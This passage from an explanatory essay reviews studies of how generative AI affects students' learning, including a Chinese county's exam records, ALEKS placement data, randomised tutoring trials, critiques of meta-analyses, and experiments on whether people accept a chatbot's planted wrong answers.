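Both studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed, not where they ended up. Suppose some pupils at a school start using AI in January and others never do. Their average exam marks might look like this:

| Group | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in January | 72 | 63 | −9 |
| Never used AI | 68 | 65 | −3 |

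The AI users used to be four points ahead of the other pupils, but in June they were two points behind. Their marks fell by nine points. The other pupils' marks also fell, by three points, so the June exam may have been harder. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves a loss of six points. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as better-educated parents, and of anything that affects both equally, such as a hard exam.

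The six points are the effect of AI only if both groups' marks would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether the two groups' marks moved together before January. Even if they did, the method fails when something else affects the AI users' marks just as they start using it. For example, a pupil who falls ill in January might turn to AI because of the illness and do badly in June for the same reason.

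### Thirty months in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of school records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a county of more than a million people in central China. The 18% and 20% in the earlier calculation of when delegation is worthwhile come from this study. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI, and teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. About 80% had used it, up from almost none in 2022.

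The bureau also supplied marks for weekly homework and monthly closed-book exams, and recorded how long pupils took to submit each homework assignment after opening it online. Before the users started using AI, their exam marks were within about 0.2% of those of pupils who never used it, and the two groups' marks had moved in parallel.

Six to ten months after pupils started using general-purpose chatbots, their homework marks were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their monthly exam marks were 20% lower, or 1.4 SD, which would take an average mark of 60 down to 48. The loss was small in the first month, grew for about half a year and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues think it grew gradually because pupils needed time to learn how to delegate work to the chatbots, and because gaps in their knowledge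 accumulated.

Pupils who reported using AI for no more than an hour a week lost 5%, while those who used it for at least five hours lost 30%. Pupils in the lower secondary grades lost 24%, and older pupils lost 17%. The third of pupils with the best marks before AI lost 24%, while the weakest third lost 16%. AI therefore narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils, though both lost ground.

The losses also differed by subject, though not in the way one might expect from what pupils said about their use of AI:

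| Subject | Average fall in monthly exam marks | Share of all pupils who reported using AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences, such as politics and geography | 27% | 30–40% |
| Mathematics | 22% | 66% |
| English | 17% | 55% |
| Chinese | 9% | 30–40% |

At most about half of the AI users said they used it for politics or geography. If only those pupils had lost marks in these subjects, they would have had to lose more than half their marks, which is hard to believe. Perhaps pupils under-reported their use, or those who delegated their mathematics to AI also stopped working at everything else. Part of the loss may also have had another cause. The pattern matters because most trials have tested mathematics, programming or languages, while the largest losses here were in the subjects closest to a history essay.

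### The entrance exams

Chinese pupils take the Zhongkao, which sorts them into high schools, at the end of grade 9 and the Gaokao, which determines university admission, at the end of grade 12. The study's main estimate is that AI users scored about 7% lower on each exam in June 2025 than they would have without AI. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao.

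The larger figures have received most of the attention. The 24% fall on the high school exam, for example, applies only to the pupils who had used AI longest, but Riley describes it as a fall in "overall student performance". The entrance exams cover several years of material, so a pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI. If these pupils keep using AI in the same way, their losses could grow towards the larger figures.

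The evidence from the entrance exams is weaker than from the monthly exams. Pupils take the Zhongkao only once, so Strömberg and colleagues had to compare each pupil's mark with their last monthly exam before they started using AI, and couldn't check for parallel trends. They do show that the Gaokao candidates who later used AI had done no better or worse on the Zhongkao in 2022 than those who didn't. A different method, which adjusted for earlier marks and family background, gave an average loss of about 5% on both exams. The order of losses across subjects was also nearly the same as in the monthly exams, and any unrelated cause of the losses would have to produce that same order.

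### Did the penalty shrink?

Among pupils who had used AI for exactly five months, the loss in monthly exams fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% in June 2025. The loss also shrank over time among a fixed group who said they had started in October 2022, so differences between earlier and later adopters don't explain the decline. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting.

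In *the 50 percent problem*, an earlier version of his essay, Riley argues against taking comfort from this. Companies now market agents that do students' tasks with even less involvement from them, and a smaller loss per user could still add up to more harm if more pupils use AI.

The early figures have a more basic problem. A pupil with five months of use in February 2023 must have started in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was also banned in mainland China, though some pupils reached it through a virtual private network. Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the survey, appeared only in August 2023. It is hard to see how pupils could have lost a quarter of their exam marks using the tools available then.

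Some of these pupils may have misremembered when they started, or counted another homework app as AI. Others may have been doing worse for different reasons. The two-year figures for the entrance exams have the same weakness, since they depend on pupils who said they started by June 2023. The 16% loss in June 2025 is a better guide, because far more pupils were using AI by then and the tools were much closer to today's.

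### Time spent on homework

The survey didn't ask pupils whether they had AI do their homework, so Strömberg and colleagues inferred it from how long assignments took. Pupils without AI almost never finished an assignment in less than 50 minutes, so the researchers classed AI users who averaged less than 50 minutes as outsourcing (their word for delegation), and those who averaged less than 45 minutes as outsourcing fully. By this measure, 58% of AI users were delegating, and 34% of AI users were doing so fully. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, the shares were 81% and 50%.

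The fast workers' marks support this reading. Their homework marks were very high, about what Chinese chatbots score on similar questions, and their exam marks were extremely low. As time spent on homework rose from 45 to 50 minutes, homework marks fell and exam marks rose steeply, which would be expected if these pupils were doing part of the work themselves. Some may have been misclassified, since a pupil who gets a good explanation from AI might honestly finish in 48 minutes.

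AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and better on homework. The AI users had not been stronger pupils before. Using AI seems to have done them little harm as long as they kept working.

Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued from these data that AI users do as well as other students, or better, once you control for study time. Riley replied that controlling for study time erases the main finding. Riley is right about the overall effect of giving teenagers a chatbot, because AI does most of its damage by leading them to work less. But Richards's comparison is useful for judging whether AI makes an hour of work less productive, and apparently it doesn't.

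Few pupils kept spending as much time as before, though. Strömberg told Riley by email that only 20 AI users ever averaged 75 minutes, each for a single month. Only four of those who had used AI for more than five months spent over 65 minutes.

Making everyone spend an hour on homework wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The pupils who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn from AI, and a pupil could let the clock run while looking at something else. The reduction in study time is also too small to explain the drop in exam marks alone. Pupils saved roughly two to three hours a week out of more than 40 hours of study, about 5% to 6%, yet their marks fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework matters more per hour than most studying because it makes pupils recall and apply what they were taught. Pupils who delegated their weekend homework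 probably also delegated smaller tasks during the week, and may have learned less from lessons they were no longer prepared for.

Pupils had closed-book exams every month throughout this time, which evidently did not stop most of them from delegating their work to AI. The problem was not visible in homework marks either. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks tended to do worse in exams. A subject teacher saw a large but not unusual drop in one subject, and the county average had fallen by only 3.4% in the first two school years. By June 2025, when many more pupils were using AI, it was down 9.9%.

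### Other explanations for such a large loss

A loss of 1.4 SD would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 8th. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's work on human capital, calls this "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. His World Bank article, *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. In the American university trial, access to an AI tutor lowered grades by 0.37 SD, which was already a big effect.

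This is partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. Strengths in one subject offset weaknesses in another, so the averages vary less between pupils than marks in any one subject, and the same loss in marks is larger when measured in SDs. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 SD, which would move an average pupil to the 20th percentile. This is still about four times the loss in the Turkish trial. Strömberg and colleagues stress that the two losses are similar as percentages (20% and 17%), but the Turkish exams were so hard that 17% was only about five marks out of a hundred.

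The small spread of the averages is itself strange. If marks in *n* subjects are equally spread out and have a correlation of *r* with one another, then

SD of the average = SD of one subject × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*)

The paper puts the SD of the average at roughly half the SD of a single subject. With eight subjects, this implies a correlation between subjects of only about 0.14, where 0 means that marks in different subjects are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. School marks are normally much more closely correlated than this. For example, pupils who are good at physics are usually also good at mathematics. With a correlation of 0.6, the same loss would be about 0.9 SD. Strömberg and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy, which is a good reason to check the result with other schools' data.

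Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, a podcast episode about the study, raises three other limitations: pupils reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. Strömberg and colleagues address the first and third. If pupils had dated their first AI use too late, their marks would have begun to fall before the reported date, and they didn't. Dating it too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly but would not change its final size. A few exams each year used the same papers across the whole county, and AI users lost 23% on these, so the result doesn't depend on how individual teachers wrote their tests.

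The harder objection is that AI use was not random. Demombynes gives the example of parents who migrate for work, as many do in parts of China. Their children's marks tend to suffer, and with less supervision the children might also turn to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if such shocks were common enough to explain the result, they should also have hurt pupils without AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. Only five pupils without AI saw their marks fall by more than 20% over half a year. Demombynes accepts that shocks can't fully explain the result and thinks they probably played a very minor role. The reply is persuasive about sudden misfortunes, but less so about a pupil who gradually loses interest in school and starts using AI as a result, although that pupil's marks would probably have begun to slip before the AI use started.

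### Supervised tests on ALEKS

The ALEKS study uses records of what students did rather than self-reports. Rismanchian and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to two kinds of problem, word problems and graph problems, instead of two groups of students. The relative falls in study time described earlier, 27% in college and 31% in high school over eleven quarters, lowered the average from about four minutes per word problem to less than three, according to FutureEd.

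Before ChatGPT, students had been taking slightly longer on word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the true falls were larger, about 36% in college and 37% in high school.

To find out whether students also learned less, the researchers looked at the placement test that determines which mathematics course a new college student can enter. Students usually take the test once at home, practise on ALEKS and then take it again, often under supervision. The program normally bases each question on the student's earlier answers, which would distort a comparison over time. But one question in 30 is chosen at random, and between 2020 and 2025 these random questions produced 6,698 supervised answers to 66 different problems.

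The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A student who gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1, and a 25% fall reduces them to 3 to 1, which is 75% right:

0.75 × 4 = 3, and 3/(3 + 1) = 75%

FutureEd reports a much bigger drop, from about 80% to about 60%, and equates it with the 25% fall in odds. But going from 80% to 60% cuts the odds from 4 to 1.5, a fall of more than 60%. FutureEd may have confused the odds with the number of correct answers, which does fall by 25%. The 80% and 60% may come from the paper's plot of yearly averages, which don't account for changes in performance on graph problems. The fall of five percentage points is the one that fits the paper's main estimate.

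Even that is uncertain, because the fall in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. A student who started at 80% could now be anywhere from just under 80% to 69%. If nothing had really changed, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037). Rismanchian and colleagues also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random a thousand times. Chance produced a result as large as theirs in 5.6% of the shuffles, or 2.7% when they swapped labels only among problems of similar difficulty. With only 66 problems, a few unusual ones could affect the result a good deal.

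On unsupervised tests the odds instead rose by 85%, which would raise a score of 80% correct to 88%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could plausibly make students better at word problems at home and worse at them under supervision. The rise at home is strong evidence that students used AI during the test, but the fall under supervision could have a separate cause. If students had become worse readers, for example, they would do worse on word problems but not on graphs. Performance on the two kinds of problem had moved in parallel before ChatGPT, so the decline in reading would have had to start at about the time ChatGPT was released, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

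The study also can't link the faster practice to the placement test results, because they came from different students, and no one observed any student using AI. The paper recommends assigning more problems that are hard to hand over to AI. This would suit McGraw Hill, which employs most of the researchers, because its ALEKS program already has many such problems. The advice may not stay useful for long, since newer AI systems can read a graph on a screen and operate the program.

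### Unaided performance and critical thinking

Strömberg and colleagues know which pupils said they used AI but rely on the pupils' memories for when they started. Rismanchian and colleagues have exact records of time and answers but can't tell who used AI. Both found quicker work, better unsupervised marks and worse supervised ones, a pattern that such different weaknesses are unlikely to have produced in both studies. Several trials that randomly assigned access to AI also found that students who had it did worse without it afterwards. Together, these studies make it fairly safe to conclude that the way most students use AI when left to themselves lowers their unaided performance over months of ordinary schooling.

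The size of the loss is much less certain. The Chinese study's 20% figure applies to AI users, while the ALEKS estimate averages over all test takers, including those who didn't use AI. It is fairer to compare the ALEKS estimate with the 9.9% fall across all pupils in the Chinese county. The ALEKS drop from 80% to 75% correct is a fall of about 6%, so the two results are closer than the headline figures, though the Chinese study covers whole exams and the ALEKS study only word problems.

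Neither study tested critical thinking directly, though the Chinese entrance exams probably come closest. A mathematics question may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use, and exams in other subjects include essays and analytical questions. But Strömberg and colleagues had only subject marks, so they couldn't tell whether a pupil had reasoned badly or forgotten the material. Forgetting would also matter, to the extent that critical thinking depends on knowing a subject.

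## When AI explains instead of answering

In the Chinese schools, AI users who still spent as much time on homework as before did about as well in exams as pupils without AI. In several randomised trials elsewhere, students with AI learned more than students without it. They mostly used it for explanations and hints, and conditions such as a teacher, a fixed study period or a tutor that taught in steps kept them working.

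### How AI could raise learning

Suppose the history student doesn't see why Luther's idea of justification by faith threatened the Church. The textbook explains it once, and the student has to wait until Thursday for the lecturer's office hour. A chatbot can explain it immediately, try again in simpler terms and answer a follow-up question about indulgences. It can also comment on a paragraph while the student still remembers writing it, perhaps pointing out that towns with presses may have been richer than those without, which the student then has to check.

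An AI tutor can also make the next problem easier or harder depending on the student's last answer. Contractor and Reyes cite research from before chatbots existed in which programs that gave feedback and adjusted difficulty helped students learn, particularly in mathematics. Simply giving students computers did not consistently improve learning.

Finally, a student who spends less time drafting can spend more time reading. Students also learn by writing, so this helps only if they learn more from the extra reading than they would have from the drafting.

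Contractor and Reyes describe this trade-off with a simple economic model. A student divides their effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both produce knowledge and improve the essay. An AI tutor increases what the student learns from each minute of research, so research becomes more worthwhile. But if AI writes the essay, the student's work no longer improves it, and they have less reason to research or write. They also gain less from the tutor, because knowing more no longer leads to a better essay. In the model, students who place a high value on knowledge let AI write the essay only if its essay is much better than their own.

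### An ordinary chatbot at an American college

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 Middlebury undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words. The topics were blockchain, carbon capture and CRISPR, a gene-editing method. For one question, students had to decide which of three barriers to carbon capture was the most critical and support their choice with examples.

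In each time slot, students in one of two computer rooms, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, which was already open. Students in the other room could use Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. A week later, without help or advance notice, they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay.

| Outcome | Average without AI | Gain from being allowed AI | Gain in SD |
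|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 |
| First essay, with AI allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Second essay, without AI | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

About 30% of the students who could use ChatGPT didn't. If ChatGPT affected only the students who used it, their test gain was about 0.4 standard deviations on the same day and about 0.3 a week later.

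These figures come from the October 2026 revision of the paper. In the July version, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 0.27 SD on both tests, or 5.1 points on the later one. The revision makes the lasting benefit less certain. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the second test would still appear about 7% of the time, and a gap as large as the one on the second essay would appear about 8% of the time. The tests were also short, so each gain amounts to less than half a question.

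The second essays matter most for critical thinking because students had to compare and judge without AI. Graders scored the AI group 0.35 SD higher on use of evidence, and also higher on style. But in the July version, the reliable gains were in style and relevance to the question, so it is unclear which skills improved. A student who remembers more about CRISPR also has more evidence to cite, and so may write a better essay without reasoning any better.

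Three features of the experiment limit what a college can expect from allowing AI. The most important is that study time was effectively fixed, because students had little else to do in the room and most used the full 35 minutes. Students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing (by about five percentage points) and a larger share reading and searching (by about four). They also enjoyed the task more. But students at home can use AI to finish early, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

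AI access also led to more cheating on the first test, where outside help was forbidden. About 4% of students without AI access cheated, compared with roughly 18% of those with it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain on that test. When they excluded everyone who later admitted cheating, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. They found no cheating on the second test, which makes its smaller gain more trustworthy.

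The weakest students also seem to have gained the least. In the July analysis, the gain on the first test was about 0.05 SD for students in the bottom quarter by college grades or SAT scores, compared with 0.40 SD for those in the third quarter by SAT score. Each quarter contained only about 50 students, so chance could explain much of this difference. But a real difference is plausible, since students may need some knowledge of a topic to ask good questions about it.

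### Asking for explanations or asking for an essay

Contractor and Reyes also had a research assistant read the students' chat logs and sort the AI users into augmentation, automation (their word for delegation) and a mixture of the two. The table compares each group with the students who couldn't use AI, in SD:

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First test | Second test | First essay, with AI | Second essay, without AI |
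|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Mixed | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Automation | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best first essays, so a lecturer who marked only those essays would have ranked these students at the top. A week later, their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had access to AI.

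Seven students are too few to show how much delegation harms learning, and that number depends on who sorts the logs. In the July version, an AI model classed 49% of users as augmentation and 32% as automation. The research assistant classed 61% as augmentation, 9% as automation and 27% as mixed. The essay result was similar under the July sorting, with the automation users' advantage falling from 0.54 SD to almost nothing. But their test scores were still slightly above those of students without AI, so the two versions give different results on whether automation users learned less.

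The students also chose how to use ChatGPT. Those who delegated knew more at the start, answering 43% of the opening questions correctly, compared with 27% for the augmentation group. The delegators may have cared less about the task or felt they had less to learn from it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by steering randomly chosen students towards a particular use of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments of this kind. In four of them, steering students towards doing their own work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The four include the test of guardrails in the Turkish trial and an experiment that required pupils to take notes while using AI.

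Steering students toward explanations didn't help in the other two studies. At the Technical University of Munich, programming students who used a tutor designed to give help in steps learned no more than students who used ordinary ChatGPT, and neither group learned more than students without AI. At the University of Nottingham, students learning Esperanto received written advice on using ChatGPT to learn. They pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam. Telling students to ask for explanations is therefore not enough, and even a tutor that gives help in steps may not teach them more.

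### Tutors built to teach

The best-known success is a tutor for an introductory physics course at Harvard, which Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues describe in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). In their trial, 194 students had lessons on surface tension and fluid flow in consecutive weeks, one with the tutor and the other in class. Half had the tutor first and half had the class first, so the researchers could compare the same students under both conditions.

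*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. The class was a demanding comparison because its students worked actively on the material with experienced instructors. Miller told Harvard (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught".

Kestin and colleagues designed the tutor around the same teaching principles as the class, so using it was very different from opening ChatGPT to get through a problem set. Students used the tutor alone, and some of the gain may come from working at their own pace. Each test covered a single introductory lesson. The researchers suggest using such a tutor to introduce a topic, which would free class time for harder problems and group work.

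Teachers played a larger part in the Nigerian trial by De Simone and colleagues (2025), which Contractor and Reyes summarise. Secondary school pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot in teacher-guided after-school sessions. Among 759 pupils, those in the programme gained 0.24 SD on an English test and 0.21 SD on the school's regular end-of-term exam, both taken without AI. The exam result is especially useful because the researchers didn't write the exam. Demombynes cites 0.31 SD, which is probably the programme's total effect, including gains in the AI and computer skills that the sessions taught directly. If the other pupils had no extra English lessons, some of the gain came from the additional teaching rather than from Copilot.

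Google has tested its own AI tutors in two countries. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors checked each draft and edited it where needed until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 76% of the drafts after changing at most two characters. The pupils did at least as well as others who chatted with human tutors. This suggests that one tutor could help more pupils if AI drafted the messages, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had corrected the other 24%.

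A larger trial in Sierra Leone, also summarised by Contractor and Reyes, comes closer to ordinary schooling. Researchers randomly chose which of 48 mathematics classes would use the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, pupils in those classes scored 0.26 SD higher than pupils in the other classes on a test taken without AI. Google has an obvious interest in this result, but it registered its plan for the trial in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable outcomes.

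A trial in Berlin complicates the advice to let students struggle first. In the trial, 334 university students read two textbook excerpts on economics, and some also had an AI tutor based on the readings. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher on an unaided exam than students with only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using it scored only 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Rotter and colleagues found an advantage for delayed access in their smaller experiment. However, the Berlin students spent the ten minutes reading rather than attempting a problem, so the trial provides little evidence about whether students should try an exercise before asking for help.

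### What an average of many studies can show

Many claims about AI's benefits rest on meta-analyses, and editors retracted one of the most cited on 22 April 2026. The paper, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan (May 2025), pooled 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported an average gain in learning performance of 0.87 SD. It also reported a moderate gain in higher-order thinking, which overlaps with critical thinking because it includes analysing and evaluating. The retraction notice cited discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, according to *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026). Ben Williamson, an education researcher at Edinburgh, writes in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* that other papers had cited it hundreds of times before it was retracted.

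*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examined the studies behind Wang and Fan's meta-analysis and a similar one by Deng and colleagues, who had found an average gain of 0.70 SD. The two meta-analyses shared 31 papers, so neither independently confirms the other. Of the 20 papers that only Wang and Fan had used, Lawson and colleagues had to discard four: a duplicate, a retracted paper, a paper that didn't compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and another meta-analysis.

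In some of the remaining studies, students still had ChatGPT during the final test, so their scores don't show what they had learned. In others, the groups received different teaching. If one class can ask ChatGPT for help and the other gets no help, the first may do better simply because it had help, and a teacher or a sheet of hints might have done as much. Many papers described the lessons too vaguely for Lawson and colleagues to tell.

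In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025) checked some of Deng's studies and reached a similar conclusion. Only a small minority of them clearly described what both groups did and also measured learning validly.

Small samples make the averages even less reliable. As in the trials of practising with AI, a small study that finds a significant effect has probably exaggerated it, and significant results are more likely to be published.

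František Bartoš and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, using 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, including some on older kinds of AI. The correction cut the average gain by about two-thirds, to 0.20 SD. Results also varied so much between studies that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.5 SD to a gain of 1.9 SD, which makes the average of little use to a teacher choosing a tool.

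Gu and Yan (2025), in *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance*, pooled 19 studies and found an average gain of 1.43 SD when teachers supported students' use of AI, but only 0.08 SD when they didn't. The larger gain would take an average student to the 92nd percentile. This is hard to believe, since structured tutoring by humans produces about 0.29 SD, according to research that Contractor and Reyes cite. The finding that students gained more with teacher support is more credible than the size of the gains.

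Strohmaier and colleagues found a similar contrast in mathematics. They update their review every two months, and the November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average gain was 0.68 SD when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons, 0.21 SD when no teacher was involved in either group, and 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. Only four studies tested replacement, and classes with a teacher may have differed in other ways, such as programme length. In nine of the 37 studies, AI helped teachers or researchers, for example to prepare lessons, so some of the benefit didn't come from pupils using a chatbot. Only three studies tested pupils again after a delay.

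The table lists these averages alongside those from two other analyses. One is *Fostering Higher-Order Thinking with Generative AI*, presented at an education research conference in April 2026. The other is by Contractor and Reyes, who included only randomised trials with at least 50 students, a control group without AI and a test taken without AI.

| Analysis | Studies pooled | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
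| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 on ChatGPT | 0.87 SD |
| Gu and Yan | 19 on academic performance | 0.68 SD |
| *Fostering Higher-Order Thinking with Generative AI* | 24 on higher-order thinking | 0.64 SD |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 37 on mathematics | 0.52 SD |
| Bartoš and colleagues | Results from 67 meta-analyses, corrected for publication bias | 0.20 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 14 randomised trials with unaided tests | 0.19 SD |

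The two analyses that did most to exclude or correct for weak evidence used different methods but gave almost the same estimate, about 0.2 SD. Even that may be too high, because Contractor and Reyes's average isn't corrected for publication bias. Their average also combines very different uses of AI, including the Turkish pupils who did worse with an unrestricted chatbot and the Nigerian pupils who improved with a teacher beside them.

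The result for higher-order thinking deserves particular caution because it combines randomised and non-randomised studies from 2022 to 2025, and Lawson and colleagues found many faults in studies from that period. The unaided essays at Middlebury are better evidence that AI can help students reason about a subject, though they come from only one experiment.

### Would students left alone gain too?

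The Middlebury students chose how to use an ordinary chatbot, and most asked it to explain things. So students don't always need guardrails to learn from AI. But these students had 35 minutes to fill, with supervisors in the room and no other coursework competing for their time, and they earned lottery tickets for every correct answer. Even then, more than a third of those who used ChatGPT had it do at least some of the work.

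Outside the laboratory, students usually gain by finishing sooner, as most AI users in the Chinese study did. An AI tutor designed for the course doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues at an American university, students with access to such a tutor took part less in the course's other activities and got lower grades.

A school can create some of the conditions under which AI has helped, by using an AI tutor in a lesson, as in Sierra Leone, or by having a teacher guide the session, as in Nigeria. The history student working alone at midnight on an essay due in the morning has to create those conditions without help, just when delegating the work saves the most time.

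## Whether people still question what AI tells them

A student who uses AI only for explanations still has to decide whether to believe them. Suppose the history student asks a chatbot why the Reformation spread. It replies that printing presses caused it, and cites a historian who found that towns with presses were more likely to turn Protestant. The student could ask whether those towns were also richer, look up the historian's article, and drop the claim if the evidence is too weak. That would be critical thinking even if a chatbot wrote the first draft. Most trials of AI in learning have tested what students know afterwards, so they provide little evidence about whether students check what they read.

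### How an error gets through

Students who trust AI may miss a chatbot's mistakes because they don't suspect there are any. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) cites a survey in which 35% of 156 students in Pakistan said they accepted AI's suggestions for their academic writing without evaluating them critically.

A wary student may also see nothing suspicious in a false answer. A classmate who is guessing tends to hesitate, but chatbots usually write false statements as fluently as true ones, so the student has to know enough about the subject to catch the error. For example, a student who doesn't know that the Council of Trent opened in 1545 is unlikely to question an answer that gives the year as 1520.

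Finally, checking takes effort. Finding and reading the historian's article might take an hour, while asking the chatbot took ten seconds. A student who doubts the claim may leave it in the essay anyway.

### What people report about their own checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically in about 60% of them. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

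Their reasons for not checking were much like the history student's. Some assumed that AI could handle a simple task, or thought the task too trivial to check. A sales representative with a daily quota had no time to think about the results. Others wanted to check but didn't know the subject well enough to tell whether the answer was right.

Workers rated their confidence in AI's ability to do each task on a five-point scale. Each extra point went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, since the coefficient in the statistical model was −0.69 and

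e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50

For example, a worker with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task has odds of 1.5 to 1. Halving those odds gives 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance. Each extra point of workers' confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with 30% higher odds of thinking critically.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, found a similar pattern among 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more. Those whose routine use was one standard deviation (SD) higher scored 0.41 SD lower on a critical-thinking questionnaire and 0.66 SD lower on one about reflective habits, such as monitoring their own understanding. Students who were confident with computers were more prone to this pattern. Confidence with technology apparently doesn't encourage checking in the way that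 confidence in one's own knowledge of a task may.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed a broader group of 666 people and reported that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, which he attributed to cognitive offloading. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), he used some performance tests as well as self-assessments, which is an advantage over the other two surveys. The journal later corrected an error in one of the paper's tables.

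All three surveys questioned people at a single point in time, so they can't show what caused what. Using AI might weaken the habit of reflecting, but students who dislike reflecting may also use AI more, and students who are bored by a course may both use AI more and reflect less. In Lee's survey, the workers with little confidence in AI may have lost it by checking its answers and finding mistakes. In that case, critical thinking lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to think critically. Gerlich's analysis of offloading has the same problem, because weak thinkers might offload more and turn to AI as a result.

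Self-reports can also be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues noticed that workers sometimes confused finding a task easier with needing less effort to think critically about it, especially when they liked the AI's answer. Students who want to seem conscientious may also exaggerate how much they reflect and play down how much they use AI. This would make AI users look less thoughtful even if AI had no effect on them. Choudhuri and colleagues used standard checks for distortion from relying on a single questionnaire and found no serious problem, but they say the associations they found don't establish causes.

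### Planting wrong answers

Researchers can get around both problems by giving people a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, choosing at random when it errs, and counting how often people go along with it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with more than 1,300 people. They used questions with a tempting wrong answer. Here is an invented one of the same kind:

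> A notebook and a pen cost £11 together. The notebook costs £10 more than the pen. How much does the pen cost?

Many people think of £1 immediately, but the notebook would then cost £11 and the total would be £12. The pen costs 50p.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. The table shows how often they then gave the answer it suggested.

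| Experiment and condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 80% |
| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
| Second, 30 seconds a question | 67% | 72% |
| Third, no pay for correct answers or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| Third, pay for correct answers and feedback | 92% | 58% |

Someone who checked perfectly would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. In most conditions the two percentages are close, so people barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, defined as adopting AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole.

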